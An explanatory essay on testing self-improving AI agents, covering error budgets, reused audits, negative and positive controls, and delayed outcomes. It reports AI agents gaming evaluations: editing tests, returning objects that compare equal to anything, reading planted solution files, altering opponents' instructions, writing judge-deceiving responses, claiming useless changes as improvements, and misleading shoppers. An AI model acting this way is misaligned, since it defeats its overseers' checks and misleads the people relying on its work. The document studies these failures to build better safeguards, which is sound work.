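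*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets a total error budget for the whole run. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The statistical version replaces the proof with a test and divides the error budget among the attempts. Under one of its schedules, attempt k gets 0.05/(k(k+1)), which is 0.025 for the first attempt and 0.00045 for the tenth.

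The test's guarantee requires new evidence, drawn after the proposer has fixed its candidate. Fresh random draws from a fixed pool of tasks meet this requirement, but the result then applies only to that pool. If the proposer has fit its candidate to the pool as a whole, the test could correctly confirm a gain on the pool that does not exist on other tasks.

In a simulation with numerical integration problems, accepting changes after a quick screening led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which limits the chance of a false acceptance across the whole run, had none in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each candidate separately at 5% also produced no false acceptances and used slightly fewer comparisons than the run-wide limit. In four other simulations, the run-wide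 limit led to fewer false acceptances than testing each candidate at 5%, but almost all the ones it prevented involved changes with no effect. It also used more comparisons and finished with less improvement.

Wu and colleagues also show that such a system may eventually stop improving, because the expected total number of acceptances is finite if the error budget keeps shrinking and each attempt can yield only limited evidence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on their budget and adds a correction for changes that alter the conditions under which the agent is judged, but it doesn't prove that the combination is safe.

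Strict rules are especially likely to reject real improvements when test sets are small. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a substantial share of candidates appeared to meet the improvement target on 56 separate audit tasks, yet only two had passed validation on 48 tasks. Estimates from 56 tasks are noisy, so it isn't clear how many of the others were real improvements.

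### Sealed audits

A sealed audit scores an agent on a fixed set of examples that the agent cannot see. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) uses one to reward an agent for getting better at predicting its environment. The reward is the fall in prediction error on the audit, so it is negative when the error rises. If the error falls from 1.0 to 0.8, rises back to 1.0 and falls to 0.8 again, the total reward is 0.2. If negative rewards were set to zero, the total would be 0.4, and the agent could increase it further by repeating the cycle.

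Adding up gains and losses this way prevents the agent from earning credit twice for the same improvement, but it doesn't prevent overfitting by itself. The guarantee requires the audit to be accurate within some margin for every model the agent might produce, and for neural networks that margin can become too wide to be useful. Mittal and Gupta also found that an attacker could exploit a reused audit that returned numerical scores. Using fresh subsamples, rounded scores, Ladder-style feedback or a single release of results kept the attack within the theoretical limit.

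An operator that reuses an audit also needs a separate held-out set that never influences a decision, like the one Guo and colleagues used to measure real game scores. Without it, the operator cannot independently measure how far the audit has been overfitted.

### Why reuse often does less harm than feared

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) looked for adaptive overfitting in eight machine learning tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling. An agent running on Claude Opus revised a training program for up to several hundred rounds, using full scores from a reused validation set. Performance on a separate holdout set closely followed the validation score on all eight tasks. When the researchers cut the feedback to a single bit indicating whether a model was the best so far, the agents did as well or slightly better.

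They think this is because successful strategies are simple. A good training program usually combines a few familiar choices, and a short list of choices can't hold much detail about particular test examples. To check this, they gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), but no access to the validation set. The agent matched the original performance to within 5% or exceeded it in 38 of 41 cases.

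The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. A fresh agent given a 128-token description failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. It also failed to reproduce six of the 64 sound results. An operator could use the same check on a suspicious gain.

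Older evidence is also reassuring. Bertran and colleagues summarise studies in which researchers built new versions of two heavily used image tests. Models scored lower on the new versions, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. A study of more than 100 competitions on the platform Kaggle also found little overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers another explanation: competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a search has fewer distinct options than there are models. However, a 2025 reanalysis of automated tuning found that overfitting was usually mild but occasionally bad enough to select settings worse than the defaults.

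Most of this evidence comes from large tests. The classification tasks in the study by Bertran and colleagues had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, while PACE used 40 problems and the online-shopping agent described earlier used 20 episodes. In the forest-cover experiment, increasing the reused test from 2,000 examples to 10,000 reduced the plain rule's overstatement from 0.43 points to 0.15. Developers of self-improving agents often use small tests because each task is expensive to run, so this evidence is less reassuring for them.

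### Fresh tasks, less feedback or larger gains

Replacing the held-out tasks removes adaptive overfitting, but the other two sources of error remain. Suppose the benefits office tests eight candidates in each of 20 rounds, using 2,000 fresh claims per round. If it splits a 5% error rate over the 160 comparisons and the versions differ on 10% of claims, the smallest gain it could detect would be about 2.8 points, compared with 5.3 points in round 20 for a reused set of 2,000.

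Those fresh batches total 40,000 claims. If the office instead held out all 40,000 as one set and reused it, it could detect gains of about 1.2 points even with REUSE's correction, but it would have to run every candidate on the whole set in each round. Reuse therefore makes sense when correct answers are expensive and running the agent is cheap. Fresh claims also reflect changes in the caseload.

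Revealing less about held-out results requires no extra tasks, and it didn't reduce performance in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. But a bare rejection doesn't show what went wrong, so the proposer needs a good set of public claims to diagnose failures.

With a small test, the office has to demand large gains or make few decisions. If two versions differ on 20 of its 200 locked claims, REUSE would require a candidate to win 18 of those 20 in round 1, a gain of 8 percentage points. By round 20, after three acceptances, REUSE would require at least 41 wins without a loss, so winning all 20 would not be enough. The office could save the locked claims for a few promising candidates, as REUSE did in its experiment, or use a looser rule and measure how often that rule accepts changes that do nothing.

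## Negative controls

The simplest way for the benefits office to find out how often its rule accepts useless changes is to submit some and count how many pass. Biologists routinely run a similar check, called a negative control, in which they repeat an experiment without the key ingredient. Any effect that remains must have another cause, such as a contaminated sample. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) brought the idea to epidemiology, where researchers often can't assign people to treatments at random.

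*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a flu vaccination study that shows how a negative control works. Vaccinated older people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated ones. But the difference was almost the same before the flu season, when there was little flu to prevent, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

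*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two conditions in Lipsitch's approach. A negative control must have no causal link to the result and must be open to the same sources of error as the real comparison. The second condition is easy to overlook in an improvement loop. If the benefits agent always gives the same answer to the same claim, an exact copy will always tie with the original. The office would record no false acceptances, although real candidates could still pass by luck or by overfitting. A candidate with reworded instructions behaves more like a real change, but the office can't be sure that the rewording has no effect.

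Five kinds of control suit an improvement loop.

| What goes in | What should come out | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the incumbent, exact or reworded | Acceptance no more often than the rule's intended error rate | The test is noisy, or the evaluator favours new versions |
| An agent that does nothing or returns everything | The lowest score, or the score of a blind guess | The score rewards something other than the work |
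| A task with no honest solution | No passes | The agent cheats and the test lets it |
| Random rewards in place of real ones | No gain | The gain doesn't depend on what the evaluator measures |
| An outcome that the change can't affect | No difference | Something else, such as an easier caseload, caused the gain |

### Two hundred changes that do nothing

Suppose the office submits 200 unmarked no-change candidates mixed in with 400 real ones. The loop accepts 14 of the no-change candidates, a false acceptance rate of 7%, and 60 of the real ones.

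If useless real candidates pass at the same 7% rate, at most about 26 of those 60 acceptances could be due to chance, so nearly half of the accepted changes might do nothing. Taking 7% of all 400 candidates gives 28, which is slightly too high because it assumes that every candidate was useless. In that case, the loop would have accepted about 28 changes, not 60.

The 7% rate comes from 14 acceptances out of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 11%, and the upper limit on chance acceptances between 16 and 44. Harmful candidates would lower the number of chance acceptances, since they pass less often than useless ones. Overfitting would raise it, and the control misses this effect because no proposer has shaped the no-change candidates to fit the test. The corrections for adaptive reuse described above address overfitting.

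Finding no failures at all is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true false acceptance rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent controls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 controls without a failure, the true rate could still be about 6%. To get the limit down to 1%, the office would need 300 controls without a failure.

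Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, make the same calculation for a judge model that checks an airline's customer-service agent. To show that the judge wrongly passes at most 5% of failed work, they would need about 59 separate failed tasks and no errors. The tasks have to be separate because errors tend to repeat, and the four runs their judge wrongly passed were all of the same task. Treating runs as independent puts the upper limit on the judge's error rate at about 20%, while counting tasks puts it at about 37%.

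No-change runs also show how much an agent varies by itself. When Wang and Qi ran the same agent twice on 50 airline tasks, 8% of the outcomes differed. Three accepted prompt changes each altered between 24% and 28% of the outcomes, on average about 17 percentage points more than rerunning the unchanged agent. In total, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average score hardly moved even though the changes had clearly altered the agent's behaviour.

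An operator can also use the controls to set the margin δ in the acceptance rule. Bots and colleagues describe a method by Schuemie and colleagues that judges whether an effect is real by comparing it with the spread of results from many negative controls. The original work used 37 controls in one case and 67 in the other. The benefits office could set δ to the tenth-largest score gain among its 200 no-change candidates, so that fewer than 5% of them would pass. A margin set this way accounts for sources of noise that a textbook formula would leave out. The office should then check the new margin on fresh controls, because it chose the margin to suit the old ones.

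### Agents that do no work

An agent that sends every claimant the same refusal on the day the claim arrives would close 100% of cases within 7 days. Running this agent once would show that an agent can get a perfect score from the office without assessing any claims, a flaw that testing on held-out claims can't reveal.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) applied this test to three benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. Its "null model" gave the same response to every question. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for answer length, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The researchers wrote the response to deceive the judge models, which are now outdated, and a blank response might have scored badly. An operator therefore needs one null agent that does nothing, to measure the score for no effort, and another that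 tries to manipulate the evaluator, to test whether this raises the score.

In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, automated a hostile version of the negative control. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent solved no tasks but scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of eight well-known agent benchmarks. On the other two, it scored about 98% (GAIA) and 73% (OSWorld).

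In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an auditing agent looks for places where the evaluator handles data that the tested agent controls. It then writes an exploit and refines it until it works on as many tasks as possible. It aims for the highest reported score without doing the intended work, because a score is easier to verify than a claim that a benchmark has a flaw. The results prove that exploits exist, but they don't show how often an ordinary agent would use them. Still, an improvement loop also searches for high scores, so it may find the same exploits.

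*Infinity Machine* used a similar audit before searching for solutions to open problems. In each of three autonomous runs, an agent tried to write invalid solutions that the automatic verifier would accept. The system replayed 18 to 24 of these attempts per run, and the verifiers rejected them all. The audits cost about one to two dollars per run and were not exhaustive.

A score can also reward an agent for returning everything. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a tool that scored agents on finding the relevant parts of a code repository. It offered a score based on recall, the share of relevant items that the agent returned, so an agent could get a perfect 1.0 by returning the whole repository. Jarmak withdrew this score after one day and made F1, which also penalises irrelevant items, the default. If 10 of 1,000 files matter, returning all of them gives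 a recall of 1.0 but an F1 of about 0.02. Jarmak notes that agents could still game the new score in other ways.

### Tasks with no honest solution

If a task has no honest solution, every pass indicates cheating or a broken test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that requires a second, incompatible answer to the same input. The agents had instructions to follow the specification and leave the tests alone.

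To check that the software-repair tasks were impossible, the researchers ran the original correct solution and an empty one, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests because one of the two solutions passed. They did not check the shorter programming problems this way because those had no standard solutions.

GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, passed 76% of the repair tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming problems with a changed answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that returned an object that compared as equal to anything, or that counted how often the test called a function and gave a different answer each time. These models are more than a year old, so the rates matter less than how much they varied with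 the set-up.

| Change to the set-up | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems with contradictory tests | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% |
| Stricter instructions, repair tasks with contradictory tests | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% |
| Hidden tests, repair tasks | Fell to nearly zero, but honest performance also fell |
| Repeated attempts with feedback, repair tasks with contradictory tests | Average rose from 33% to 38% |
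| An option to stop and flag the task, repair tasks with contradictory tests | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

In the benefits office, an impossible task might be a claim that depends on a medical report due in three weeks. An agent that closes it within 7 days must have decided without the report. The office could include a few such claims in every round and track how many the agent closes. A rise would be evidence that the loop is selecting for shortcuts. These claims must not count towards the score, or the loop would select agents that close them.

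Impossible tasks can also be risky. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Whether or not that contributed to the attack, it is a good reason to run these tests where the agent can't reach outside systems.

A related control leaves the task solvable but plants a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a mock file system to 21 text games. In some games, it contained the solution, or source code with a bug that the agent could exploit. In two-player games, it contained the opponent's instructions, which the agent could read or alter. Because the shortcuts were planted, a program could detect their use without a judge model.

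| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Altered the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

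A model's rate of taking one shortcut poorly predicts its rate of taking another, so an operator who plants only one kind of shortcut can get a misleadingly good result. The rates are also imprecise. Those for the bug come from about 25 runs per model, so a 20-point gap between two models could be due to chance. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent was only looking around.

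Hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In runs of ten word games with a lasting memory, after reading the solution once, agents almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but it could also be because the agents already knew where to find the solution file. Either explanation is a concern for a self-improving agent that keeps its memory between rounds.

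### Random rewards and unaffected outcomes

In a loop that retrains a model's weights, the operator can replace each reward with the result of a coin toss. If the model still improves, it can't have learned from the evaluator's verdicts, because it never received them.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without the random-reward control, a developer might have credited all 29.1 points to the correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that the same family of models also gained when the reward depended only on the answer's format, or even when it favoured wrong answers.

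Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 test, and on a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

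Another possible explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one training step can move the model, strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. It also says that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's. *Checking the Checkers* lists model strength as a third explanation and considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

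*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) weakens the case that contamination is a complete explanation. It reports that training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards, on prompts containing a maths instruction followed by random text instead of a question, raised accuracy on held-out problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result depended on the instruction, and the random text alone had a sharply different effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Perhaps the training mostly taught the models to lay out their reasoning and answers as instructed.

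A random reward is an imperfect negative control because the model can make a real gain without useful feedback, so it works better as a baseline. In the Qwen experiment, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random rewards did. That difference is a better estimate of the evaluator's contribution than the total gain.

For a loop that edits prompts or code, the equivalent is to accept candidates at random and compare the final agent with one selected by score, using fresh tasks. Sun and colleagues did something close to this. They removed the hidden test from the forest-cover loop and found no significant difference in the final gains, although the proposer still had a large development set to guide it.

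Once a change is live, the office can also measure something the change shouldn't affect. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives the example of infections in the first 10 days after a COVID-19 vaccination, before the vaccine could plausibly work. If a study finds a benefit during that period, its method is biased.

Suppose the office changes how its agent handles housing claims, and the share closed within 7 days rises by 6 percentage points. Staff process disability claims by hand, and in the same month the share of those closed within 7 days rises by 5 points. Most of the improvement in housing claims then probably has a cause other than the change, such as a quiet month. But this reasoning fails if the agent has freed staff to spend more time on disability claims, because the change would then have caused the second rise. It also fails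 if a quiet month affects the two kinds of claim differently.

### Known improvements that the loop must accept

A rule that rejects everything never accepts a useless change, so it would pass the office's test with 200 no-change candidates. Positive controls catch this failure because they contain a real difference that a working evaluator must detect. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide to research with health data, describes both kinds of control as questions whose answers are already known.

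Wang and Qi found that an evaluator on their own company's platform did not detect a flaw it was meant to penalize. The evaluator, a judge model, scored the diversity of training examples before the platform retrained an agent, and it was supposed to give a lower score when a few source tasks supplied most of the examples. In the deployed setting, Wang and Qi raised the share from the most common task from 33% to 83% in four steps, but the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It returned the same score after they removed every mention of imbalance from its prompt.

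Nobody had noticed the problem because the judge always returned a score and never reported an error. Comparing two identical sets of examples wouldn't have exposed it either, since a judge that always returns 0.250 correctly scores them the same. Two larger judge models did respond to the imbalance in the same data, and the deployed judge responded in some settings. With six source tasks instead of three, its average score fell from 0.938 to 0.371 as the imbalance grew.

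They remedied this by stating the rule as a number: if one task supplies more than half of the examples, the score can be at most 0.10. The judge followed this rule in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it never scored the same data that low. They also recommend a "delete the signal" test, which removes the property a judge is meant to assess and checks whether the score changes. The test took 40 calls to the judge, and they advise repeating it whenever the model, prompt or request format changes.

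A judge can have high accuracy without being able to tell good work from bad. If 95% of an agent's work is good, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate. Wang and Qi instead use the Matthews correlation, which compares the judge's verdicts with trusted ones on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge that gives the same verdict every time scores 0.

*Infinity Machine* used both positive and negative controls in a search for planets in telescope data. Its final referee accepted 47 of 60 catalogued candidates (missing 22%) and 30 of 49 planets known from a second type of image (missing 39%). It accepted none of 80 random fake claims, but by the rule of three it could still accept almost 4% of such fakes. Its error rate on deliberate exploits could be much higher. An earlier referee had no cap on credit for events seen only once or twice, and one proposer noticed this and submitted 279 of them.

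A loop has to rank solutions as well as accept good ones and reject bad ones. In another *Infinity Machine* run, the task was to build a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 31 inputs in order, using as few comparisons as possible. The agent that wrote the task reversed the score by mistake.

| Comparisons in the network | Score |
|---|---|
| 186 (the standard design) | 1.000 |
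| 180 (the record) | 0.455 |
| 179 (would beat the record) | 0.364 |

The verifier passed every check because it accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but the loop would have treated a better network as worse. This mistake did no harm because no agent found a better network. A positive control should therefore include two valid solutions whose correct order is known.

An operator can create such a pair by deliberately damaging the agent. Wang and Qi made weaker agents by deleting sections of the instructions, such as the part about cancelling bookings. The benefits office could install a damaged version as the incumbent in a test copy of the loop and submit the intact agent as a candidate. The planted instruction in the PACE experiment worked the same way. The damage should be about as large as the gains the loop usually finds, since a rule that detects a 30-point gain may miss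 a 2-point gain.

Suppose the loop accepts 40 of 50 such repairs, or 80%. Together with the false acceptance rate of 7%, this lets the office estimate r, the number of real improvements among its 400 candidates:

0.80r + 0.07(400 − r) = 60.

The solution is about 44 real improvements, of which the loop would have accepted roughly 35 and rejected 9. It would also have accepted roughly 25 useless changes. This estimate is rough because it treats every candidate as either useless or as good as a repair.

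### Recognised controls and unknown hacks

An agent may recognise a control and behave well only there. A capable model could suspect a trap if it finds a contradictory test or a solution file left in plain view. Anthropic's reward-seeking model, for example, appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, so a control without one would have missed the problem. Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts should therefore look like ordinary work and vary from round to round. No-change candidates avoid this difficulty because the agent has nothing unusual to recognise.

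Selection can have the same effect even if no agent suspects anything. A loop that keeps only agents that pass the controls will also favour agents that avoid the planted shortcuts but use others. Even if hard gates reject changes that fail some controls, the operator should keep other controls that never influence acceptance.

Planted faults also cover only the hacks that their designer thought of. The planet referee was rewritten four times. Two of the rewrites closed loopholes that proposers had exploited, and the other two came after the operator found faults by checking claims and testing the referee. Each fault could become a new control only after someone had discovered it.

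Even a well-chosen control can give the wrong answer. *Negative controls* warns that a normal result may hide two biases that cancel out, and that a control can fail because of an error that doesn't affect the real comparison. In the first case, a judge might add 3 points to any new version while a slower test server takes 3 points away. A no-change candidate would then tie with the incumbent, but a real candidate that runs fast enough to avoid the server penalty would keep the unearned 3 points.

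Negative controls also test the evaluator and the acceptance rule, not each change that the loop accepts. The agent that refuses every claim proves that the closing rate can be gamed, but it doesn't show whether last month's accepted change made decisions worse. To find that out, the office has to check whether those decisions were later overturned.

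## Delayed outcomes

The benefits office has to wait 90 days to find out whether a change made decisions worse, by checking which quick decisions still stand. Hasty decisions raise the closing rate on both public and held-out claims, but they count as failures in this delayed measure once someone overturns them.

The office can use this outcome by accepting each change provisionally:

1. A candidate that passes the ordinary tests goes into use for some of the new cases, while the old version keeps handling the rest.
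2. A random draw decides which version gets each case.
3. The office waits until it knows the outcome of every case in both groups.
4. It compares the groups and either confirms the change or rolls it back. (Who makes that decision is a matter for escalation, discussed below.)

Because the draw is random, anything else that changes in the meantime, such as a quiet month or a new rule, affects both groups alike. In a before-and-after comparison, its effect would look like an effect of the new version. The office also has to count every case it assigned, including those still open after 7 days. The new version closes some cases that the old one would have left open, so comparing only the quick decisions would compare different kinds of case.

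The office needs a rule for unclear results before it starts. Keeping a change unless the new version is clearly worse will let most useless changes stay, while rolling it back unless the new version is clearly better will lose many small improvements. Rolling back by default better prevents false acceptance, but keeping by default may make sense for a change that also cuts costs.

### About three tests a year

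In the office's example, the intended value falls from 54% to 51%. The number of cases needed in each group to detect that fall is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two values. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.54 and 0.51, the formula gives about 4,340, and a standard correction for small differences between counts raises this to about 4,400.

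Two groups of 4,400 take up most of a month's intake of 10,000 cases. The office then has to wait 90 days for the outcomes of the last decisions, so one test takes about four months. If the tests run one after another, the office can complete three a year, while a weekly loop runs 52 rounds. Each test would still have a one in five chance of missing a fall of 3 points.

Detecting a fall of 10 points would take about 400 cases per group, but detecting a fall of 1 point would take about 39,000, or nearly eight months of intake.

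Sometimes a different outcome shows the harm with far fewer cases. The 3-point fall is small because it combines a large rise in closures with a large rise in reversals. Quick decisions that are later reversed go from 6% of all cases to 24%, and about 70 cases per group would be enough to detect that rise. The office would still have to wait for the reversals, and it would not yet know whether the extra closures made up for them. Still, finding that far more people have their decisions reversed under the new version than under the old one would be a good reason to look closely before confirming it.

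### Early results as stand-ins

Medical researchers face the same delay when they test a drug that is meant to prevent deaths years later. They often measure a surrogate instead, meaning an early result that stands in for the later one. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is safe. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. Besides requiring S to predict Y, his criterion requires that

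P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

In other words, once researchers know a patient's surrogate result S, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help them predict the outcome Y any better. The treatment's whole effect on Y has to show up in S.

The benefits office's closing rate fails this criterion, which requires quick decisions by the new version to stand as often as those by the old one. The new version's quick decisions stand 68% of the time, compared with 90% for the old version's.

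The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example of how a surrogate outcome can mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The trial admitted only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, then randomly gave them either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Because the drugs had suppressed irregular beats in all of these patients, measuring heartbeats more carefully would not have revealed the danger.

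A single early measure is easy to game. In 2019, the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a surrogate index. Researchers use older data that contain both the early measures and the later outcome to fit a model that predicts one from the other. They then apply the model to a new experiment that has only the early measures so far, and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups. In a job-training experiment in California, the first year and a half of employment records would have let researchers estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

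The method assumes that the experiment assigns the treatment as good as randomly, that the early measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion, and that the relationship between the early measures and the outcome is the same in the new experiment as in the older data.

An index built on the closing rate alone would mislead the office. In the office's old records, 90% of quick decisions stand, so the index would predict a value of 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% for the new version. It would therefore show a gain of 13.5 points, although the value actually falls by 3 points.

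A second early measure could correct this. Suppose quick decisions stand 95% of the time if the file was complete and 50% of the time if it was thin. The old version made 11% of its quick decisions on thin files, and the new one makes 60% of them that way. The index now predicts

0.75 × (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 51%,

which is correct.

An improvement loop is especially likely to break these assumptions, because it searches for whatever raises the score. If the loop used this index to choose changes, it could favour a version that pads thin files with irrelevant documents. The files would look complete, but the relationship learned from the old records would no longer hold. The office can use an index to drop bad candidates early, but it should keep checking the predictions against decisions that have reached 90 days.

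### Simulated sign-ups

A second advantage of measuring a result in the world is that the agent's own account can't influence the measurement, and this holds even without a delay. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a web service whose agent ran for six weeks and counted new analysis as progress. The agent approved all 57 of the rounds it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

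That was a single uncontrolled case, so the researchers built an experiment in which an agent edited a web app's sign-up pages. After each change, a program simulated a fixed group of users and counted how many signed up. The agent had no network route to this program, and the researchers checked this at the start of every run. They tried three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three runs of six rounds for each.

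In all 54 rounds, the agent claimed that its change was an improvement. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

| What decided | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Accepted changes with no gain | Highest sign-ups (average) | Final sign-ups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model as judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulated sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

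The zero in the last row follows from that rule's definition, since it accepted only changes that raised sign-ups. The judge read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and its instructions warned it about decorative edits. It still approved a redesigned page header that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16. It accepted four of the ten changes that brought no gain and five of the eight that raised sign-ups. With so few changes, these results are consistent with either a coin toss or a moderately good judge.

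The same judge accepted no useless changes on a second task, where success meant meeting five listed requirements that it could check in the files. Park and Choi conclude that the judge lacked information, not ability. The results fit that conclusion, but the simulator made the missing information unusually important. It calculated sign-ups from four properties of the page: whether it had a clear button, how large it was, how many steps it required and how long the text was. The judge could not learn the weight of each property from the files. With different weights, it might have done much better, and Park and Choi claim only that the gap exists, not that it is a particular size. They defend their design by pointing to real online experiments, in which by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to help.

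This was a small pilot with one agent model and one open-ended task. Its outcome was immediate and free of noise, because the same simulated users returned in every round. The pilot is therefore better evidence for measuring results outside the agent's own text than for waiting for delayed results. Results from real users would be noisy, so a rule that accepts any increase would also accept about half of all useless changes by chance.

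Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether the test had accepted its change, without the number of sign-ups. The final average was 110.0 instead of 113.0, a negligible difference given only three runs. Like the earlier results on limited feedback, this suggests that an operator can withhold the numbers with little effect on the outcome.

### Training on simulated hindsight

During training, a simulation can also replace waiting for real outcomes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers about products whose features only the model could see. When training rewarded ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the true benefit to shoppers fell. One model claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did.

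The researchers' remedy is to show the rater how the advice turned out. A language model simulates the shopper's decision and its result, such as a television that lacks the required feature, before the advice is rated. Another language model supplied the ratings during training, and the researchers then tested the trained models with 200 people. True utility was −1 for buying a product that missed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

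| Model trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after learning the result | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two models, so an improvement loop that used those ratings as its score would not have favored the honest adviser.

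Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the adviser says, so the adviser gains nothing by raising false hopes. This removes the reward for misleading the rater, but the adviser can still be rewarded for steering people towards choices that the simulator overrates. The outcome of the shopping task was also easy to simulate, since a product either meets a stated requirement or doesn't. A simulator for the benefits office would have to predict which decisions survive an appeal, and an agent trained on it could learn to make bad decisions that the simulator wrongly predicts will stand. Liang and colleagues say that more complex, multi-stage settings will need other forms of hindsight.

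### AI-written code after it passes the tests

Software projects keep detailed public records, so researchers can follow AI-written code beyond its tests. The first check after the tests is review by a project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. Some were badly written, and others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

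That estimate allows for considerable inconsistency in reviewing. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes in the sample, although their projects had merged all of them. With human work as the benchmark, the agents scored about 24 points lower under review than under the automated tests. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents couldn't respond to criticism and the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The merge decisions were also hypothetical, so the study shows the value of stricter review but doesn't show the value of waiting to see how merged code performs.

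In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted later fixes to code that projects had merged. Within 30 days, a verified fix followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent-written changes and 2.34% of 4,063 human-written ones. In projects that had both, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived in the first week, so a short wait can give an early warning.

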